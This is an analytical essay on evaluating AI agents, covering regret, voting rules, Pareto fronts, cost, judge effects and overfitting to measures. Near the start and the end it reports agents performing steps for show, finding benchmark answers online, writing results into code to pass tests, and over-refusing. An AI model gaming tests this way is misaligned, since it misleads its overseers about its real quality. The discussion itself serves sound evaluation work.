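Once evaluators reward visible steps, an agent can learn to take those steps without letting them affect its decisions. It might open the policy and ignore it, or ask the customer a question and do what it had already planned regardless of the reply. ShellBench has 87 criteria that check whether the agent's answer names the files it used, but an agent could name a file it hadn't read properly.

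An evaluator can check whether an agent used a document by changing what the document says. Suppose the evaluator lowers a policy's refund limit from 30 days to 14, and the customer's order is 20 days old. If the agent opens the new policy and still issues the refund, it may have ignored the policy or misunderstood it. The evaluator may need several such changes to tell which.

### When the procedure is wrong

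Strict rules can also give a good decision a failing grade. In one ShellBench task, the user wants a restaurant for dinner and a note that names the files behind the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, it failed only because it did not name the required files. Marking this omission is fair because the user asked for the file names, but these attempts got the same grade as one that recommended a closed restaurant. Reporting the choice and the explanation separately would distinguish these failures.

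A required step can also waste time. If the agent must ask the customer to confirm an order number that is already on the screen, skipping the question is the better choice. Evaluators can look for such steps in runs that broke procedure but served the user well. They can then replay those decisions with and without the step to see whether it prevents enough mistakes to justify the time it takes. This reasoning doesn't apply to steps required for reasons other than preventing mistakes, such as protecting privacy or a customer's right to refuse.

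### Chance in an agent's own lessons

An agent that writes lessons from its own runs is also judging decisions after seeing their results. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons written after an unlucky failure led some new sessions to choose the less reliable tool. Lessons written after that tool had succeeded by chance did almost no harm. Sessions chose it 0.4% of the time with such a lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

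Two changes to the instructions for writing lessons reduced the effect of an unlucky failure. One added a note to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, which lowered the share of sessions that chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the share to 3.1%. The results varied by model. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the share fell from 39.1% to 33.1% with the note and to 6.6% with the shared instructions, but for Mistral Large 4 it stayed between 15% and 18%.

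Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have been enough to find the affected models. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after unlucky failures, but its fresh sessions never chose the tool after reading them. Grok 4.7 named the tool in none of its lessons after such failures, yet its sessions chose it 10.5% of the time.

Nakayashiki tested these remedies only where a failure gave no new information about the tool. If the tool had broken, instructions that make an agent slower to change its mind could lead it to keep using that tool.

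## When the criteria disagree, and how to combine them

An agent can have low regret and still break the company's rules, or it can follow every rule but cost ten times as much. Anyone choosing between agents must then decide how much each criterion counts. The same problem arises even with a single kind of score when different agents do best in different situations.

### Three rules, three winners

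Suppose three agents face two equally likely situations. An agent's regret in a situation is the best score any of the three gets there, minus its own score.

| Agent | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 25 | 47.5 | 25 | 30 |

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the agent whose largest regret is smallest:

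choose a to minimise max over s of [max over d of u(d, s) − u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is agent a's score in situation s, and d ranges over all the available agents. C's regrets are 100 − 70 = 30 and 50 − 25 = 25, so the rule selects C. A has the highest average score, and B has the highest worst-case score.

C is never more than 30 points short of the best available score, whereas A can fall 50 short and B 60. Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe its use in planning infrastructure, where nobody can say how likely each future is. They simulated choices between three options with random costs from 0 to 1 in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. A planner who knew the probabilities could have averaged 0.325, so ignoring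 them raised the average cost by only about 1% in this simulation.

The average is the better rule if the evaluator knows the odds and the results add up over many cases. Over 1,000 cases, A would earn about 50,000 points, C 47,500 and B 45,000. But A leads only if the probability of situation 1 is above 5/11, or about 45%, and B leads below that. C never leads alone, because its scores are halfway between A's and B's. An evaluator who can't tell whether the probability is 40% or 60% has a reason to prefer C, because it gives up fewer points than a wrong choice between A and B would.

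The worst-case rule suits users who can't make up for a very low result later. Its weakness is that a situation in which every agent does badly can determine the choice. Suppose we add an outage in which A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2. The worst-case rule now selects C because it scores only one point more than B in the outage. Puppe and Schlag (2006) call this focus on the lowest payoffs a central objection to the rule. Minimax regret still selects C for the same reason as before, since no agent's regret in the outage exceeds 2.

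### Agent D and Chernoff's objection

Adding agent D, which scores 0 in situation 1 and 90 in situation 2, raises the best score in situation 2 from 50 to 90. Every other agent's regret there therefore rises by 40.

| Agent | Regret in situation 1 | Regret in situation 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 65 | 65 | 30 |
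| D | 100 | 0 | 100 | n/a |

Adding agent D changes the minimax regret choice from C to B, even though D ranks last and B ranked last before D was added. The average and worst-case rules avoid this because they score each agent independently.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest, a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, points out that Chernoff gave no argument for this principle beyond his own sense of what is reasonable.

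People can also exploit this effect. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in at least one situation, someone can make it win by adding a suitable extra option. For example, a supporter of A could add an agent that scores 180 in situation 1 and −100 in situation 2. Without D, the largest regrets would then be 80 for A, 110 for C, 140 for B and 150 for the new agent, so A would win. They also prove that any rule based on a smooth function of regrets has this weakness unless it is equivalent to maximising average score under some set of probabilities. An evaluator who uses a regret-based rule without probabilities therefore can't also satisfy Chernoff.

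One reply is that D is relevant because it shows that 90 points were achievable in situation 2. If D had scored 0 and 45, it would have changed nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that an option that is never strictly best can't affect a minimax regret ranking, so nobody can manipulate the rule with a decoy that is worse than an existing option everywhere. Manski replies that consistency has no value for its own sake. He cares about how well the decision-maker does, and no other option matches or beats a unique minimax regret choice in every situation. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that whether such axioms apply depends on the context of the choice. Savage himself did not stay with the rule, and his *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

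These replies work better for someone choosing an action than for a leaderboard. A customer who can buy B or C but not D gains nothing from knowing that D would have scored 90. Leaderboards can avoid the problem by measuring regret against a fixed reference policy. If a planner scores 100 and 90, the regrets of A, B and C are the same as in the second table. B wins whether or not D enters, and the ranking can change only if someone changes the planner.

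### Success against cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured how far accuracy and cost diverge. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. On each benchmark they looked for the Pareto front, the set of agents with the best accuracy for their cost.

The most expensive agent was on the front in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort in four each, and DeepSeek R1 in none. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the setting with more reasoning had equal or lower accuracy.

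The models date from 2025, and the prices have probably changed more than the accuracy scores. OpenAI had already cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. Counting tokens instead of dollars also changes which models are on the front. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but in only one when measured by dollars. A developer who runs a model on their own hardware may care more about tokens, while a customer who pays the listed price will care about dollars.

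### Stability, caution and precision

Stability can conflict with exploration. A coding agent that always opens the same file first is consistent, but its runs never show whether starting with another file would have been more useful. A bandit algorithm such as UCB takes different actions in different runs because its early rewards differ. An evaluator can distinguish this variation from randomness by restoring the same history several times and comparing the next actions. UCB will repeat its choice unless actions are tied, so any other variation suggests an erratic agent. The test would wrongly flag Thompson sampling, which randomises deliberately.

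Caution can conflict with usefulness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details. Under one benchmark's instruction not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 declined some tasks for which it had found the right answer. Pan and colleagues argue that abstaining or handing the task to a person should count as reliable behaviour when the agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete. Without that condition, an agent that handed over every task would get a perfect score.

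Weighing the harm of a mistake against the benefit of a success makes this trade-off explicit. Suppose agent X handles all 100 cases and gets 90 right, while agent Y handles 60, gets them all right and hands over the other 40. If handovers do no harm, Y is better when a mistake does more harm than three successes do good. If each handover does a quarter as much harm as a success does good, the break-even point rises to four successes.

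Precision conflicts with the evaluator's own budget. One evaluation on that web-browsing benchmark cost over $450 on average, so even a few repeats are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on it at all, because they expected a bill of about $20,000. How much an evaluator gains from repeats depends on where the variation comes from:

variance of average score = (variance between tasks)/n + (variance between runs of a task)/(n × k)

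Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of runs per task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the two variances are 0.20 and 0.05.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five times each | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 500 tasks, once each | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running new tasks is much better than repeating old ones for estimating an average accurately. Repeats become more useful when two agents face the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel. Repeats are also the only way to measure consistency, and replays are often the only way to find out which decision caused a failure. An evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore run many tasks once and use the rest of the budget to repeat and replay a random subset.

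### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × criterion 1 + w₂ × criterion 2 + …

A weighted sum assumes that a point on one criterion is always worth the same number of points on another. When the evaluator knows that rate, as with money spent and money earned, a weighted sum is hard to improve on. When nobody knows it, the weights are guesses. A weighted sum also lets an agent offset serious violations with low cost, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average reliability score.

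Rescaling the criteria can bring back Chernoff's problem. Suppose each agent's total is its success rate minus 0.3 times its cost divided by the highest agent's cost. Agent X succeeds 80% of the time and costs $2, and agent Y succeeds 70% of the time and costs $1. Their totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so Y wins. A third agent is then added that succeeds 60% of the time and costs $10. It comes last, but it raises the highest cost, which shrinks the cost penalties for X and Y. Their totals become 0.74 and 0.67, so X wins. A fixed penalty per dollar would prevent this.

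Evaluators can also report the weights at which the winner changes, instead of defending one set. For A, B and C, the winner changes when situation 1 has a weight of 45%. The same check would have revealed the near-tie in RegretBench, where the model that ranks first depends on the token price.

### Minimum thresholds

An evaluator can instead set a minimum for some criteria and use another criterion to rank the agents that meet it. This assumes that no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below the minimum, which is a natural way to treat legal requirements and serious harm. If every agent must score at least 20 in both situations, A drops out and C has the highest average of those left. If the minimum is 30, only B is left. Adding D changes neither result, because D falls below both minimums.

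The threshold decides the winner here, so it needs a justification. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in a noisy measurement also has a large effect. Suppose an agent may break a rule in at most 5 of 100 test runs. An agent with a true violation rate of 4% will fail this test 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% will pass 44% of the time. Evaluators can require a margin of safety, but good agents then fail more often unless the test has more runs.

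### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front requires no weights or thresholds, only that the evaluator knows whether higher or lower is better on each criterion. An agent is on the front unless another agent is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

Because this approach assumes so little, it often leaves too many agents on the front. A, B, C and D are all on it. If 20 agents had unrelated scores on two criteria, an average of about 4 would be on the front, and with five criteria about 14 would be. Measurement noise also puts some agents there by luck. A bad agent can be on the front too. The cheapest agent is there even if it almost always fails, unless an equally cheap agent beats it.

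Kapoor and colleagues draw a stricter front, which allows users to mix agents at random. Suppose one agent succeeds 40% of the time for $1, another 50% for $6 and a third 70% for $11. Choosing between the first and third with equal probability gives 55% for $6 on average, so the second is no longer on the front. D matters in the earlier table because mixing it with A can beat B in both situations. Choosing A 44% of the time and D 56% of the time gives average scores of 44 and 50.4, compared with B's 40 and 50. Mixing is reasonable for a company with thousands of similar cases, but it doesn't help a user with a single case, who may get a zero, which B would never give them.

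### Voting and Nash averaging

Averages also depend on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark happens to contain. With ten nearly identical maze tasks and one coding task, an average mostly measures skill at mazes. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, a rating method unaffected by such copies. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks agents to get a high score and the other picks tasks to keep it low. Each agent's rating is its average score, weighted by how often the task player picks each task at equilibrium.

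For A, B and C, those weights are 5/11 and 6/11, and all three agents tie at 45.5. With D included, A and D tie for first at 47.4, ahead of C at 46.3 and B at 45.3, so the agent ranked last by minimax regret is joint first under Nash averaging.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that Nash averaging can discard most of the evidence. On 54 Atari games with eight agents, it gave weight to only four games. When they added scores for a human and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only one was the same. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 did not come first.

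They proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The evaluator never has to compare points in one game with seconds in another, and can borrow voting methods whose properties are well understood:

| Method | Selects an agent that wins every head-to-head | Near-copies of agents don't change the winner | Groups of tasks that agree on a winner still agree when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
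| Borda, plurality, approval | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that always picks a definite winner can have both the first and third properties. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by giving each agent a probability of winning. If three agents beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each has a one-third probability of winning.

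The choice of method often has little effect on which agent ranks first. All nine methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried put the same agent, Rainbow, first on Atari. Another agent, A3C, ranged from second to fifth because it won many games outright but did poorly in others.

Voting ignores the size of a win. An agent that scores one point higher than its rival for speed on six tasks but deletes a customer's data on the other five would win the vote. Ignoring size can also produce ties. The four agents rank A, C, B, D in situation 1 and in exactly the reverse order in situation 2, so every head-to-head is a draw. Borda and the methods based on head-to-heads therefore give a four-way tie, and plurality, which counts only first places, gives a tie between A and D. Voting is also open to Chernoff's objection, since according to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025),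 no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in real data from 2023 and 2024 models. They ranked models on accuracy, speed and answer length in a school-subject test and averaged the three ranks. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude overall. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude but not GPT-3.5 down a place on speed. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

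Comparing models only in pairs avoids such reversals but can produce circles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They looked for circles in 57 subjects and found them in 51. They advise checking first whether the pairwise results form a consistent ranking. If the results don't, the evaluator should look for a model that beats every other one and, if there is none, report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 had a consistent ranking, 21 had only a model that beat every other one, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

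### How fragile is a ranking?

A leaderboard's order may depend on which tasks its designers chose. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores up to March 2026. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. A simple average of the two benchmarks would therefore rank these models mainly by their answers to science questions.

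The judge can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose two judges grade agents X and Y on the same runs:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 80 | 66 | 73 |
| Agent Y | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| X's lead | 8 | −4 | 2 |

Variance analysis splits these scores into parts:

score = overall average + agent effect + judge effect + agent–judge interaction + noise

Judge 2 is 8 points harsher on average, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it lowers both agents' scores. The interaction between agent and judge does threaten the ranking, because X's average lead is only 2 points and changes by 12 from one judge to the other. Grading more runs would make each judge's figures more precise without settling which agent is better. The evaluator needs more judges, or people to check which judge is right. The same analysis works for tasks, prompts and scaffolds, and it shows which of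 them the evaluator should sample more widely. With only two judges, the estimate of the interaction is rough, and separating it from noise takes repeated grading.

Combining several judges by vote also requires choosing a voting method. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that two methods that agree when every judge ranks every model can give different results when some judges leave models out.

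A simpler check is to repeatedly draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the ranking each time. Gordienko and colleagues did this for subjects with a consistent pairwise ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the full order stayed the same in only 75.6%. This resampling measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it can't show whether the whole benchmark tests the wrong skill.

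### When a measure becomes a target

Developers can use any of these measures to train an agent, or to choose among many trained versions. The winning score then overstates quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and measures each with an error that also has a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring version will be about 18 points above average on the measure but only about 9 in quality.

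Suppose one of the 100 versions has learned a trick that raises its score by 40 points without improving its quality. The developer will almost always select that version, even though on average it will be no better than the rest.

An agent can score well on many of these measures without making good decisions. It can lower its regret against a planner by copying the planner's mistakes, become perfectly consistent by refusing every task, or achieve good calibration by giving the same vague probability to every claim. Combining measures helps when a trick that improves one score worsens another. For instance, an agent that refuses every task will fail a minimum success rate. Combining measures does not help when one trick satisfies them all, such as finding the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's answers online, and several in which agents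 wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

People can also manipulate the evaluation. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can submit prompts to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers, so someone could raise a model's rating by sending many similar prompts that suit it. Their rating method extends the idea behind Nash averaging to contests with more than two sides, such as two models and a prompt, and adding exact copies of a prompt doesn't change the ratings. They argue that developers who compete on such a rating will improve their models more broadly. That may hold when the manipulation consists of adding duplicates, but the method doesn't protect against a model that has memorised the answers.

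Training on one measure may also leave another almost unchanged. Sun, Wang and colleagues rewarded a small model for accurate probabilities, but it hardly improved at decisions made in a separate conversation. An evaluator who looked only at the accuracy of its probabilities would have overestimated the benefit of the training.

Testing the selected version again on fresh tasks removes the part of its lead that came from measurement error. It won't expose the 40-point trick, which also works on fresh tasks. To detect the trick, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training or selection, such as an expert's review of a random sample of trajectories. If the trained measure keeps rising while the expert's ratings stay flat, the agent is probably learning to score well on the measure without making better decisions. The expert's ratings remain useful only if the developer doesn't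 also use them to choose versions.
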